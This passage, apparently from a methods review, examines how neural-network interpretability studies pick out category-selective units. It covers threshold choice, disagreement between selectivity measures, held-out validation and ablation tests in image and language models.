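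A plot of accuracy against the threshold is also useful, but it should include the share of relevant pictures that still activate the neuron. *Human-like Content Analysis for Generative AI with Language-Grounded Sparse Encoders* (2025) finds that higher activation thresholds make the labels of its neurons more accurate and leave fewer neurons active. Choosing the threshold by accuracy alone would therefore push it towards the top of the scale, where hardly any pictures activate the neuron.

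### Reading the plateau

In *NeurFlow* (2025), the choice of neurons changes little across a wide range of settings. The method picks up to 16 important neurons for each target neuron, using a parameter *k* that is normally 50. For *k* from 30 to 190, an average of at least 14 of the 16 neurons matched those picked at *k* = 50. The average levelled off at 14.9 in one of the two networks, but in the other it was still falling, from 15.6 at *k* = 60 to 14.0 at *k* = 190. *NeurFlow* describes the results as independent of *k*, which is slightly too strong. Reporting the minimum average match and the range of *k* would tell readers more.

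How wide a plateau looks depends on the axis. In the table above, the widest plateau on a linear scale runs from 3.52 to 10.3 and contains only A. On a logarithmic scale, where equal distances are equal ratios, the widest runs from 0.38 to 1.27 and contains A, B, C and D, because the ratio of its endpoints is 3.3, compared with 2.9 for the plateau containing only A. The logarithmic scale is arguably the natural one, since the factor is itself a ratio, and it favours an ensemble that includes D, the unit with a single spike. A plateau shows that the selection stays the same over a range of thresholds, but not that the selected units are reliable or prefer sandals.

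Often the conclusion is more stable than the ensemble. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017) reports that changing the overlap score required of a concept detector changed the number of detectors in every network but left the order of the networks the same. That is enough to support a claim that one network has more detectors than another, though not a claim about how many it has. (It concerns only the overlap score and leaves the 0.5% activation cutoff untested.)

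### When there is no plateau

In a layer with exponentially distributed unit means, the ensemble shrinks smoothly, from 14% of the layer at factor 2 to 5% at factor 3. Mean activation in such a layer declines gradually from strong units to weak ones, with no distinct group of active units, though the units may still be highly selective. A count such as "the sandal ensemble has 135 units" depends as much on the factor as on the layer, so the full curve of ensemble size against factor should replace it.

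A comparison between networks can hold across thresholds if one curve stays above the other throughout, but if the curves cross, the result depends on the threshold. Suppose that in a second layer of 1,000 units, 100 units have a mean activation five times the layer mean and the rest share a low mean. Its ensemble contains 10% of the units at factors 2, 3 and 4. The exponential layer has the larger ensemble at factor 2 and the smaller one at factor 3, so a paper that reports only factor 2 and a paper that reports only factor 3 will each find a clear difference, but in opposite directions.

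When a later experiment needs a definite set of units, for instance to switch them off, a researcher can still run it with the top 20 and again with the top 50. It is better to choose these numbers before seeing the results, because otherwise the researcher could use the sweep to pick the one threshold that supports the hypothesis.

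## How far different methods pick the same units

When two methods select different units, either they rank the units in different orders or they select different numbers of them. If the orders are the same, moving one cutoff can make the two sets match, but otherwise there may be no pair of cutoffs that makes them match.

This table collects the results for the invented layer. None of these settings selects a background unit.

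| Method | Setting | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median above a pooled quantile (Method 1) | 0.97 | – | – | – | – |
| | 0.95 | yes | – | – | – |
| | 0.85 | yes | – | yes | – |
| Mean above *k* times the leave-one-out mean | *k* = 1 | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| | *k* = 2 | yes | yes | yes | – |
| | *k* = 3 | yes | yes | – | – |
| Density and higher-unit count (Method 2) | *ε* = 0.05 | yes | yes | yes | yes |
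| | *ε* = 0.2 | yes | yes | yes | – |
| | *ε* = 0.3 | yes | yes | – | – |
| | *ε* = 0.4 | yes | – | – | – |
| Selectivity index, sandals against the rest | above 1/3 | – | yes | yes | yes |
| *d*′, sandals against the rest | above 0.65 | – | yes | yes | yes |
| Average precision for sandals | above 0.75 | – | – | yes | – |

The leave-one-out rule and Method 2 both start from the mean activation, so as their cutoffs loosen, both add units in the order A, B, C, D. All the differences among their seven rows come from the cutoff. For example, a factor of 2 and a radius of 0.3 give different results for C, but reducing the radius to 0.2 makes the results match.

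Ranked by median, A comes first and C second, followed by the sixteen background units, with B and D tied for last. No quantile makes Method 1 select just A and B, and no factor makes the mean rule select just A and C. The only non-empty sets that both rankings can produce are A alone and the whole layer. The methods therefore disagree about B because they use different summary statistics.

Unit A passes nine of the ten settings that use only the sandal pictures and none of the three that also use the other categories. The methods disagree on A because they use different data. The index and *d*′ both select B, C and D, but partly because of where the cutoffs happen to be set. Raising the *d*′ cutoff to 2 leaves only C, whereas any index cutoff that admits C also admits B and D.

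### The comparison in the 2023 preprint

The 2023 version of *Emergent representations in networks trained with the Forward-Forward algorithm* compares Methods 1 and 2 in an appendix, using a quantile of 0.99 and a radius of 0.2. In one example, Method 1 finds two active units and Method 2 finds one. Tosato and colleagues also fitted a straight line to the ensemble sizes from the two methods across all their settings, and got a slope of 0.98 and an intercept of 9.95. They call the two methods' results "qualitatively similar" and conclude that switching between them does not affect their main findings.

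The slope means that when one method's ensemble grows by 100 units, the other's grows by about 98 on average. It describes only size, and two ensembles of the same size can contain different units. In the invented layer, Method 1 at a quantile of 0.85 selects A and C, and Method 2 at a radius of 0.3 selects A and B, so the Jaccard index of the two ensembles is 1/3. In the preprint's example, the index is 1/2 if Method 2's unit is one of Method 1's two, and zero if it isn't.

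The intercept matters because the ensembles of most interest are small. On MNIST, the preprint's FF ensembles have about two to six units. The table shows what the line predicts for ensembles of various sizes and the highest Jaccard index each pair of sizes allows.

| Size by one method | Size predicted for the other | Highest possible Jaccard index |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 11.9 | 0.17 |
| 6 | 15.8 | 0.38 |
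| 100 | 108 | 0.93 |
| 300 | 304 | 0.99 |

The intercept is negligible when a method finds 300 units. But when one method finds only two, the intercept means the other finds six times as many, so most of the larger ensemble must be missing from the smaller one.

When ensemble sizes vary widely, a single layer can also produce a slope near 1. Suppose that in nine layers one method finds about 4 units and the other about 14, and the two counts are unrelated across these layers. In a tenth layer, the methods find 300 and 304. The fitted line then has a slope of 0.98 and an intercept of about 10, almost exactly the published values, because the tenth layer determines nearly all of the slope. The preprint's data may not look like this, but the slope and intercept alone don't rule it out.

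The line may also fit the small ensembles poorly. The example in which one method picks two units and the other picks one lies roughly ten units below the line, so either the example is unusual or scatter among the large ensembles has raised the intercept. If scatter has raised the intercept, the two methods could agree well for FF and the line would not show it. A scatter plot restricted to the FF layers would show which is true.

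At a quantile of 0.99, the limit derived earlier, 2(1 − *q*)*n*, allows Method 1 to select at most 15 of 784 units, unless many activations are tied. Without such ties, the intercept of about ten is two-thirds of the largest ensemble that Method 1 can find. If many activations are tied, the large ensembles that determine the slope may come from a few saturated layers. The comparison also doesn't directly test the quantile of 0.95 used for the preprint's table of ensemble sizes.

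The claim that these ensembles are small holds under both methods, because even an FF ensemble of 16 units is only 2% of a layer. The preprint's ordering of the three MNIST layers is much less certain, because the differences between layers are smaller than the intercept.

The claims that ensembles are specific to a category and that similar categories share units depend on which units a method selects, and the regression provides no evidence about that. Tosato and colleagues could have tested this by reporting the Jaccard index between the two methods' ensembles for each category. Two random sets of ten units in a layer of 784 share 0.13 units on average, so even three or four shared units would have been strong evidence of agreement.

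The published version better supports the general picture, because a third selection rule and retrained networks again gave small ensembles in FF. But all three rules assess units on one category at a time, so agreement between them can't establish selectivity.

### Gale and colleagues' comparison in AlexNet

Gale and colleagues made the most detailed early comparison of selectivity measures, applying several to the same units. They sampled 233 filters from conv5, AlexNet's last convolutional layer, and 2,738 units from fc6 and 2,239 from fc7, the two fully connected layers that follow. Besides localist selectivity, precision and CCMAS, they computed each unit's maximum informedness, which is its highest informedness across all categories and thresholds. They also measured *recall*, the share of a category's images above a threshold, with the threshold set so that either all or 95% of the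 images above it belonged to the category.

None of the 5,210 units was localist. In fc7, 1,487 units had a CCMAS above 0.9, but only 14 had a precision above 0.9. These are 66% and 0.6% of the sampled units, so a reader could conclude from the same layer that highly selective units are the norm or that they hardly exist. (The number 0.9 doesn't mean the same thing on both scales. A CCMAS of 0.9 requires a category's mean to be 19 times the mean for everything else, while a precision of 0.9 requires 54 of the top 60 images to share a category.)

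The measures also disagreed about which units were best:

| Unit | How it was chosen | CCMAS | Precision, top 100 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| conv5, unit 78 | highest CCMAS in its layer | 0.75 | 0.05 |
| conv5, unit 0 | highest precision in its layer | 0.55 | 0.77 |
| fc6, unit 582 | highest CCMAS in its layer | 0.93 | 0.01 |
| fc6, unit 1199 | highest precision in its layer | 0.92 | 0.95 |
| fc7, unit 31 | highest CCMAS in its layer | 0.94 | 0.11 |
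| fc7, unit 255 | highest precision in its layer | 0.90 | 0.97 |

Across the sampled units, the highest correlation between any two of the four selectivity measures was 0.38, between precision and CCMAS, which means that one accounts for only about 14% of the variation in the other. The lowest was 0.09, between CCMAS and recall at 95% precision.

Unit 1199 in fc6 shows how one unit can get such different scores. Of the 60 photographs that activated it most, 59 were of monarch butterflies, so it easily passed the usual criterion for an object detector. But those 59 were under 5% of the 1,241 monarch photographs that the network classified correctly, and another 72 didn't activate the unit at all. A lower threshold included far more of the monarchs and gave an informedness of 0.82, but about 99% of the photographs above that threshold showed something else.

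Gale and colleagues call the 99% figure a false-alarm rate, but that term normally means the share of *other* photographs that pass the threshold, which can't be more than 18% for this unit. The 99% is so high largely because only about one in 580 photographs shows a monarch. In a test with equal numbers of monarchs and other pictures, the same unit would do quite well. So "poor object detector" is a fair description for a search through 1,000 categories, but less so for a choice between two.

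The highest recall at perfect precision was 0.08, for unit 255 in fc7, because at least one photograph of something else activated the unit more strongly than 92% of the monarchs did. A single mislabelled photograph among more than 700,000 can lower the score this much. Precision ignores almost all of the butterflies a unit misses, and recall at perfect precision can depend on one image, so the two measures give opposite impressions.

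### How zeros inflate CCMAS

If a ReLU unit outputs zero for most photographs, its mean over the photographs outside a given category is close to zero. Almost any category with a few strong responses then has a mean many times higher, and therefore a high CCMAS. Gale and colleagues tested this by also calculating each unit's CCMAS for the category with the second-highest mean. If the measure picked out a single preferred category, this second score should be much lower than the first.

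| Layer | Average CCMAS, top category | Average CCMAS, second category |
|---|---|---|
| conv5 | 0.491 | 0.464 |
| fc6 | 0.844 | 0.821 |
| fc7 | 0.848 | 0.831 |

The typical fc6 unit scores 0.844 for its first category and 0.821 for its second, so its mean activation for each is about 12 and 10 times its mean for everything else. It is therefore about as "selective" for the second category as for the first. Unit 0 in fc7 scored 0.813 for maypoles and 0.808 for chainsaws, but the most common category among its top images was orangutans, with a precision of 0.14.

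The butterfly unit gave zero for about 83% of all photographs but only 5.8% of monarchs. Leaving out the zeros from both groups would reduce its CCMAS from 0.92 to an estimated 0.6. The 0.92 combines two differences of similar size: monarchs activate the unit about 5.5 times as often as other photographs do, and about four times as strongly when they do. Leaving out the zeros wouldn't make the score better, though, because giving zero for most other photographs is part of what makes the unit informative.

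Conversely, a unit can have high precision but a low CCMAS. In an invented example by Gale and colleagues, a unit responds strongly to all ten categories, but its responses to one are 0.1 higher than its responses to the rest. Its precision is 1 and its CCMAS is 0.06. Raising a unit's resting level therefore lowers its CCMAS, even if the differences between categories stay the same.

A similar effect appears among seven units in VGG-16, another image classifier, that *Network Dissection* had labelled as bus detectors. Gale and colleagues tested them on 100,000 photographs, 300 of which showed buses. The unit with the lowest precision, 0.08, had the second-highest CCMAS, 0.80. It was also the quietest of the seven, responding to only 22% of the photographs without a bus label. (Some of those photographs may contain buses, because each image has only one label. This would make the precision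 of all seven units look too low.)

Human judgments also often disagreed with CCMAS. Gale and colleagues generated artificial images that strongly activated each unit and asked volunteers whether the images had an object in common. At least 80% of the volunteers saw a common object for only 4.3% of conv5 units and 3.1% of fc6 units. Among those fc6 units, the object matched the category with the highest CCMAS for only 19%. For one conv5 unit, the volunteers saw dogs and the most activating photograph was of a retriever, but the category with the highest CCMAS was "monitor".

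### Agreement about face-selective units

Lado and Dobs compared four measures, each with its own cutoff, in the version of VGG-16 that had learned to recognise both faces and objects:

- **Face selectivity index** above 0.3, which they describe as a response to faces at least twice as strong as to other pictures. (It is strictly 1.86 times.)
- ***d*′** above 0.65.
- **Wilcoxon rank-sum test**, which compares the order of the responses, at *p* < 0.001.
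- ***t*-tests** of faces against each other category, combined as in the localizer of Prince and colleagues.

For single positions, the index selected up to 20% of units in a layer, while none of the other three measures selected more than 3% in any layer. In the layer where the index selected 20%, its Jaccard similarity with any other measure is therefore at most 0.15. For whole kernels, *d*′ selected the most, up to 35%. A correction factor that converted index percentages to *d*′ percentages for single positions would make the comparison worse for kernels.

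Zeros probably explain at least part of the reversal. Suppose a single position gives 1 for 4% of faces and 1% of other pictures, and zero otherwise. Its index is 0.6, well above the cutoff, but its *d*′ is only 0.2 because most faces don't activate it. Suppose a whole kernel instead averages 1.5 for faces and 1.0 for other pictures, with a standard deviation of 0.5 for both. Its index of 0.2 is below the cutoff, but its *d*′ of 1 passes. Pooling over positions leaves fewer zeros and steadier responses, which raises *d*′ relative to the index.

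Lado and Dobs also compared how the measures ranked the units, using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones. From the seventh convolutional layer onwards, the average correlation between measures was higher in a trained network than in the same network before training. It rose with depth only in the trained network. How well two measures agree therefore depends on the layer and the training as well as on the measures.

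For kernels in the last convolutional layer, *d*′, the *t*-tests and the Wilcoxon test gave similar rankings. The index gave a different ranking, which was the closest to one based on switching kernels off, though not very close. The similarity among the first three is almost guaranteed by how they are calculated. With the same pictures for every unit, *t* is roughly *d*′ times a constant, and for bell-shaped responses the rank-sum statistic also rises with *d*′. The four size-based statistics that Oskin tried agreed for a similar reason. Agreement among three such related measures should count as little more than one piece of evidence.

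Two measures could also have a high rank correlation over a whole layer and still disagree about which units are selective. If 3% of the units are selective, the other 97% largely determine the correlation.

### Measuring the overlap directly

In *Evaluating Neuron Interpretation Methods of NLP Models*, Fan, Dalvi and colleagues (2023) compared six ways of ranking a language model's neurons by their relevance to a linguistic concept, such as a part of speech. Two of the methods use activation statistics directly, and four use a classifier trained on the activations. For BERT, they took the top 10, 30 and 50 neurons from each method in three layers and measured the overlap between every pair of methods with the Jaccard index.

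Each method's average index with the others ranged from 0.086 to 0.269, compared with 0.021 for randomly chosen neurons. For sets of equal size, an index of 0.269 means that two methods share about 42% of their neurons, and 0.086 means about 16%. The methods agree far more than chance would produce, but two methods still typically pick mostly different neurons. The abstract's figure of over 60% shared neurons applies to the best-performing methods and is not the typical overlap. The simplest method, which subtracts a neuron's mean for all other words from its mean for the concept, had the highest average overlap.

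Fan and colleagues propose counting each method's selection as a vote, on the hypothesis that neurons chosen by several methods are more informative. This is reasonable if the methods make different mistakes. It fails in the invented layer, where ten of the 13 settings in the first table use no data from categories other than sandals. If each setting counts as one vote, A gets nine and B and C get eight each, although A barely distinguishes sandals from anything else.

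A low overlap also needs to be compared with a baseline, because the same method can select different units when the test material changes. *Calibrated concept profiles* (2026) provides one for 169 concepts in a language model. It varies the reference level for a neuron's ordinary activation, which depends on the type of token and its position in the text. Coarser reference levels gave sets of neurons whose median overlap with the original sets was 0.73 to 0.87. For 78 to 167 of the concepts, depending on the reference level, the overlap was lower than when the test material was redrawn and the reference level was unchanged. The choice of reference level therefore had an effect beyond sampling variation.

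The choice of stimuli can affect which units are selected as much as the choice of statistic. *On Emergent Social World Models* (2026) applied eight localizers to 20 language models and found that different sets of stimuli may identify different groups of units. One localizer often selected less than 1% of a model's units. Two papers that report "units selected by a localizer" may therefore be describing different units, even if they used the same statistical test.

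### Comparing papers that used different measures

The results from AlexNet and VGG-16 show that percentages of selective units from different measures can't be compared directly. If one paper reports that 20% of units are face-selective by the index and another reports 3% by *d*′, the two networks could be identical. The gap was wider still in AlexNet's fc7, where about a hundred times as many units scored above 0.9 on one measure as on the other. Both networks are convolutional and trained by backpropagation, so the size of the gap may differ in Forward-Forward (FF) networks. But the zero activations that cause much of the disagreement are common in any sparse ReLU layer, and FF layers are very sparse.

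The formulas given earlier convert an index into a ratio of means and *t* into an approximate *d*′, but no formula converts the index into *d*′, because the index does not measure the spread of the responses. Comparisons within each paper are safer than comparisons between papers. If two papers test the same pair of networks with different measures and both find more selective units in the first network, that result holds under both measures, even if their percentages are far apart.

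The most reliable solution is to apply the same measure to both networks, which requires the activations or the trained weights. Gale and colleagues published their code and their AlexNet activations, so anyone with a new measure can test it on the same units.

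## Checking the chosen units on new images and by switching them off

A selection rule picks the units with the highest scores on one set of images, and part of any high score is luck. A researcher who then measures the selectivity of those units on the same images is counting luck as evidence. Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues call this "double dipping" in *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience* (2009).

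In a network with fixed weights, chance enters through the choice of pictures. Suppose no unit in a large layer really distinguishes sandals from coats, and a researcher keeps the 5% of units with the largest difference in favour of sandals. With 50 pictures per category, the chosen units will seem to prefer sandals by about 0.4 standard deviations on average, but this preference will vanish on new pictures. The false preference is about 0.9 standard deviations with ten pictures per category and only 0.09 with 1,000. Double dipping is therefore a serious problem for small localizers but a minor one for the full FashionMNIST test set.

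The bias also affects comparisons that weren't used for selection. A simulation shown by MRC CBU, a brain-research unit in Cambridge, selected a brain region by contrasting the first of four conditions with the fourth. The first and second conditions had the same true effect, but they appeared to differ significantly (*p* < 0.01) in the data used for selection. This false difference did not appear in independent data. In the same way, units chosen for preferring sandals to coats will look a little too selective for sandals over sneakers, because both comparisons use the same sandal pictures, including those that raised the units' activations by chance.

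### Selecting on one half and measuring on the other

The remedy is to split the images of every category at random, select units on one half, and report their selectivity on the other. Here is an unlucky split of the five sandals in the invented layer:

| Unit | Mean, sandals 1 and 2 | Mean, sandals 3 to 5 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.945 | 0.87 |
| B | 1 | 0 |
| C | 0.33 | 0.28 |
| D | 0.40 | 0 |
| Each background unit | 0.05 | 0.05 |

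On the first two sandal images, the leave-one-out rule at factor 2 has a cutoff of 0.331. It selects A, B and D, while C falls just short. The three selected units have an average activation of 0.78 on these images and 0.29 on the other three sandal images, where B and D do not activate. When applied to those three images, the rule selects A and C instead.

Near-duplicate images, such as several photographs of one sandal or neighbouring frames of one video, should go into the same half of the split. Otherwise, the units may be tested on images almost identical to those used to choose them.

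Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2025), in *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, ran this check on language models with 67 grammatical phenomena, each represented by 1,000 pairs of one correct and one incorrect sentence. For each phenomenon, they found the 1% of units that best separated correct from incorrect sentences, doing this once for each half of the pairs. The two sets shared between 63% and 95% of their units, averaged over seven models. When they repeated the procedure with correct sentences randomly labelled "incorrect", the overlap was 1.03%, almost exactly what chance would give. This control takes little computation and works just as well with images.

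A more direct check is to measure the difference itself on held-out material. *On Emergent Social World Models* describes a ten-fold version, which selects units on 90% of the stimuli and tests them on the remaining 10%, ten times over. For three of the simple localizers, the selected units still distinguished the two conditions in at least nine of the ten folds. For the stricter localizers, which require a difference in every pairwise comparison, this happened in only five to seven. A stricter rule can thus give a less reproducible selection, probably because the lowest of several *t* values is a noisy number. (The test was two-sided, so a reversed preference would also have counted as a success.)

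### Images of a different style

Images in both halves of a split dataset share the same style. Every FashionMNIST sandal is a small grey picture on a black background, so a unit that detects thin bright strips on black would pass a test on held-out images, however the dataset was split. Photographs of sandals on a beach would be a harder test.

Prince and colleagues checked their units on a colour set with 80 pictures in each of five categories. They ran the localizer again on these pictures and compared each unit's new *t* value with its old one, which is more informative than counting how many units pass both times. *Modeling Category-Selective Cortical Regions with Topographic Variational Autoencoders* (2021) reports a similar check with four collections of face photographs, three of them with over 10,000 images each. In two networks whose units lie on a two-dimensional sheet, the clusters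 of face-selective units kept their positions and sizes. This is good evidence that the result doesn't depend on the particular face photographs, but a preference for faces over objects also depends on the objects, so a full check would change those too.

A unit that doesn't respond to pictures in the new style may still be selective, because the whole network may have failed on them. Reporting the network's accuracy on these pictures helps readers distinguish a network-wide failure from an unselective unit.

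No set of test images can fully establish that a unit is selective. *When and where do feed-forward neural networks learn localist representations?* (2018) cites the human neuron that responded to pictures of Jennifer Aniston. The patient saw only about 100 images, and a later estimate was that 50 to 150 other images would also have activated the neuron. The 2018 study avoided this problem by using a task with so few possible patterns that the network could be shown all of them. This is impossible with photographs, and the paper leaves it to experimenters and reviewers to decide what a reasonable set is.

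### Switching units off

Held-out images show whether a unit's preference is real, but a network may make no use of it. *Ablation*, also called lesioning, tests this:

1. Measure the network's accuracy for each category.
2. Set the activations of the chosen units to zero for every image, and leave everything else as it is.
3. Measure the accuracy again, on images that played no part in the selection.
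4. Repeat with equally many random units from the same layer, many times.

If the chosen units have a special role in recognising sandals, switching them off should reduce accuracy more for sandals than for other categories, and should reduce accuracy for sandals more than switching off random units does. Both comparisons are needed because accuracy for sandals might fall the most whichever units are switched off, and the chosen units might matter more than random ones for every category.

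Prince and colleagues studied a network that had learned without labels, so they first trained a simple classifier on its second-to-last layer to recognise the 1,000 categories of ImageNet, a large photograph collection. They then silenced all the face-selective units and recorded how recognition of each category changed. They did the same with the units selective for scenes, bodies and words.

ImageNet has no "face" category. Silencing the face units reduced accuracy most for several dog breeds and for objects that often appear with people, such as seat belts and cradles. The ten most affected categories lost 53.2 percentage points of accuracy on average (counting the network as correct if the right category was among its top five guesses). Silencing the scene units instead raised accuracy for the same ten categories by 2.4 points.

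Using the same images to pick the ten worst-affected of 1,000 categories and to measure the damage would also bias the result. Prince and colleagues used half of the test images to find the ten and the other half to measure the damage. This mattered because each half had only 25 images per category, and an accuracy measured on 25 images is uncertain by about ten percentage points.

They also found that the more strongly a category activated a group of units, the more removing those units hurt performance on that category (mean *r* = −0.57). Some of this correlation follows from the method, since zeroing a unit that is already at zero changes nothing. The correlation was near zero for random groups of the same size, but such groups probably respond about equally to most categories, which leaves little variation in activation to correlate with performance.

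Random units are a weak control in a sparse layer. Three units chosen at random from outside the sandal ensemble of the invented layer are usually all background units, and removing an activation of 0.05 hardly matters. Silencing almost any set of active units would have a larger effect. A fairer control matches the chosen units in mean activation but not in selectivity. *What Do Neurons Listen To?* reports that silencing 26 neurons shared by the classes "classical" and "jazz" affected classification more than silencing random neurons. This is encouraging, but equally active neurons would have been a harder comparison.

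Zero is also an unusual activation for some units. Unit A gives about 0.9 for every category, and the next layer's weights were trained with that input. Zeroing A removes a constant from every sum in the next layer, which could reduce the network's accuracy even though A carries almost no information. Replacing A's activation with its average keeps the constant and removes only the variation between images. If zeroing a unit reduces accuracy but replacing it with its average does not, the unit was acting as a bias.

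In a Forward-Forward network, zeroing a unit can remove most of a layer's goodness without changing the label the layer chooses. For sandal 3, A contributes 0.81 of the layer's goodness of 0.94, so zeroing it removes 86% of the total. But the network compares goodness between candidate labels, and if A's activation is 0.90 whichever label the image carries, all ten totals fall equally and the layer's choice stays the same. Hinton's networks also rescale each layer's activity, so without A the remaining activations for this sandal would be 2.7 times as large when they reach the next layer. Keeping the original scaling factor prevents this.

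### Which metric predicts the damage

If selectivity metrics find the units that a network relies on, ranking units by selectivity should give a similar order to ranking them by lesion damage. In the comparison by Lado and Dobs, the face selectivity index came closest to the lesion ranking, but its correlation with that ranking was only −0.29, which accounts for about 8% of the variation. The minus sign presumably means that the most damaging kernel had rank 1.

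In Lado and Dobs's other test, the choice of metric made much less difference. They selected 96 kernels with each of the four metrics and trained a classifier on the activations to tell 100 people apart, with ten pictures of each. Accuracy was nearly the same for all four metrics, which they take as a sign that the metrics capture similar task-relevant information.

The 96 chosen kernels might identify faces well simply because they make up almost a fifth of the layer's 512 kernels, and many other sets of that size might do equally well. A result for 96 random kernels would settle this, but Lado and Dobs do not report one. The task also differs from what the metrics measure, since a kernel can respond strongly to all faces without helping to tell one face from another.

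A small experiment in *Target-Oriented Pretraining Data Selection via Neuron-Activated Graph* (2026) supports comparing categories instead of ranking by the mean, though it scored a language model's neurons by their estimated impact rather than their activation. Switching off the 28 neurons whose scores differed most between examples of a target task and random text reduced performance by 17.8%. Switching off the 28 with the highest average score had a negligible effect, as did switching off 28 random neurons.

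### Contrast localizers in language models

The localizer has faced a harder test in language models. In *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks*, Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues (2025) looked for units that support reasoning about other people's beliefs (theory of mind) and units that support mathematics, in 11 language models and five that also take images.

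For theory of mind, they contrasted ten stories about a person with a false belief with ten about an outdated photograph. For mathematics, they contrasted 100 sums using numbers from 100 to 200 with 100 using numbers from 1 to 20. They recorded every unit's average activation over each text and ranked the units by their *t* values for the contrast. Then they zeroed the top 1%, the bottom 1%, or a random 1% of units and gave the models multiple-choice tests.

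Removing the top units did not lower performance significantly more than removing the controls on any of the six tests. On MATH, a set of written mathematics problems, removing the bottom units lowered performance significantly more than removing either the top units or random ones. On all three theory-of-mind tests, removing the units from the arithmetic localizer lowered performance more than removing the units from the theory-of-mind localizer. The experiment therefore did not show that the localized units were causally important for their tasks.

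The result for the bottom units is less strange than it looks because these units are also selective, but in the opposite direction. Jamaa and colleagues describe them as the least activated, but they are the units with the most negative *t* values, which means they respond more to easy sums than to hard ones. They could well be useful for mathematics. Units with *t* near zero would be a neutral control.

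The contrasts were also narrow. A unit that detects three-digit numbers would score highly on the arithmetic localizer without doing any arithmetic. With only ten stories in each condition, chance alone could give the top 1% of units an apparent difference of more than one standard deviation. A test across 11 models can easily miss a modest effect, so the result doesn't show that the units are irrelevant.

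*On Emergent Social World Models* improves on several of these points. It covers more models, uses 100 new stimuli per condition, and takes its control units from those with *t* closest to zero. Averaged over all models and localizers, removing the theory-of-mind units reduced theory-of-mind performance by 0.25 on the scale of the statistical model. This was only 0.06 more than the reduction from removing the control units (credible interval 0.02 to 0.11), so removing the control units apparently did about three quarters as much damage. The difference was clear for only a few of the eight localizers, and removing the units selected by two of these also impaired the ability to keep track of objects in a story. The causal effect is probably real, but it is small and not very specific.

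Kryvosheieva and colleagues got a stronger effect with grammar. They selected units on half of the sentence pairs and measured accuracy on the other half:

| Units removed | Loss, selected units | Loss, random units |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5%, set to zero | 5.34 points | 0.97 points |
| 1%, set to zero | 7.61 points | 1.68 points |
| 5%, set to zero | 15.17 points | 12.72 points |
| 1%, set to a mean | 7.88 points | 5.82 points |

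At 5% the damage is so general that it hardly matters which units are chosen, so small sets test the selection better. The last row is harder to interpret because the mean was a single number for all the units in a model. It wasn't the usual value of any particular unit, and setting a unit to an unusual value can itself cause damage. The averages also cover large differences between models, from 0.76 points in DeepSeek to 20.91 in Gemma.

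### Testing a concept on generated images

*Select, Hypothesize and Verify* calls ablation a destructive intervention and proposes a constructive one, which is to make new pictures of whatever a neuron supposedly detects. The method, SIEVE, has three stages:

1. **Select.** Apply the percentile-to-median ratio described earlier, with a threshold of ten, and collect the 20 most activating images of each neuron that passes.
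2. **Hypothesise.** Crop each image to the part that activates the neuron most, group similar crops, and use CLIP to find the two concepts from a fixed list that best match each group.
3. **Verify.** Have an image generator draw each concept many times, and count how many of the drawings activate the neuron more strongly than 99% of the original images did. This share is the *activation rate*.

For one neuron in an image classifier, stage 2 produced both "small round beards" and "curly dense coat". Their activation rates on new drawings were 0.26 and 0.98, respectively, so only the second concept was kept. Testing on held-out drawings can expose a concept that just happened to be common among the top 20 images.

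However, SIEVE's reported advantage over CLIP-Dissect, an earlier method, is overstated. With the same list of concepts, the average activation rate is 86.3% for SIEVE and 57.9% for CLIP-Dissect. But SIEVE's figure leaves out every concept whose rate was below the initial average, which is bound to raise it. Without this verification stage, SIEVE's average is 72.9%, still a clear improvement at 1.26 times CLIP-Dissect's rate instead of 1.49 times. Testing the surviving concepts on a second batch of pictures would give an unbiased figure.

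The activation rate also tests only whether a neuron responds to the labelled feature, not whether it responds to other things too. A neuron that responds to any kind of fur would pass the test for "curly dense coat", so the generator should also draw straight coats and bare skin. The generator must also be able to draw the subject well. Its pictures did not closely resemble the satellite images that one network was trained on, and SIEVE's average for that network fell to 75.5%.

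The paper includes one ablation, of a ResNet-50 neuron (neuron 39) that responds mainly to cats' eyes. Switching it off reduces accuracy mainly for cats and their relatives. The neuron's selectivity therefore matches its causal role, but it is in the layer just before the output, where each unit feeds the category scores directly.

### Selective units and important units

Earlier work had found that a unit can have one of these two properties without the other. In *Under the Hood of Neural Networks*, Meyes, Waubert de Puiseau and colleagues (2020) trained small convolutional networks on MNIST, FashionMNIST and a set of handwritten Japanese characters. They arranged all the units of a network on a map, with similarly responding units close together, and coloured it separately by activation, by class selectivity, and by how specifically removing a unit affected one class.

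For both trousers and pullovers, the three colourings highlighted different regions. Removing some units improved accuracy for pullovers. Meyes and colleagues concluded that neither activation, selectivity nor the effect of ablation is enough by itself to show a unit's importance.

The conclusion is sensible, but the evidence is mostly visual. The activation maps show the response to a single picture, and a correlation between the three measures would have been more convincing than a comparison of colours. The ablation index is also unreliable, because it has the same form as the selectivity index but changes in accuracy can be negative. If removing a unit changes accuracy by 2 points in one class and by an average of −1 point in the others, the index is 3/1 = 3, although it should not exceed 1.

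There is reason to treat selectivity and importance as separate even without these maps. A perfect sandal detector can't affect the network's output if its outgoing weights are all zero, and the network may perform far worse without Unit A even though that unit is unselective. Across their 67 phenomena, Kryvosheieva and colleagues found no significant relationship between how consistently the same units were selected and how much damage removing them did.

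Ablation can also miss important units, because networks often store the same information several times. If two units both detect sandals and the next layer needs only one of them, removing either one has no effect, but removing both does severe damage. *Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer* (2026) reports that switching off a language model unit that separates function words ("the", "of") from content words had a negligible effect on the model's predictions. Removing the whole feature, meaning the pattern across all units in the layer that carries it, harmed the predictions 148 times as much as removing a random pattern of the same size. A unit's activity can therefore be reliable evidence that the network is using a feature, even if the network could do without that unit.

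A defender of selectivity metrics can reply that they were never meant to predict lesion damage, and that a selection method should be judged by the question it is used to answer. This seems right. Finding out what a unit responds to requires held-out images, preferably in more than one style, and the answer wouldn't be wrong just because switching the unit off failed to have the expected effect. Tosato and colleagues' claim that ensembles are small and specific to a category is a claim about what units respond to. A linear probe is the better tool for testing whether a layer contains information about a category.

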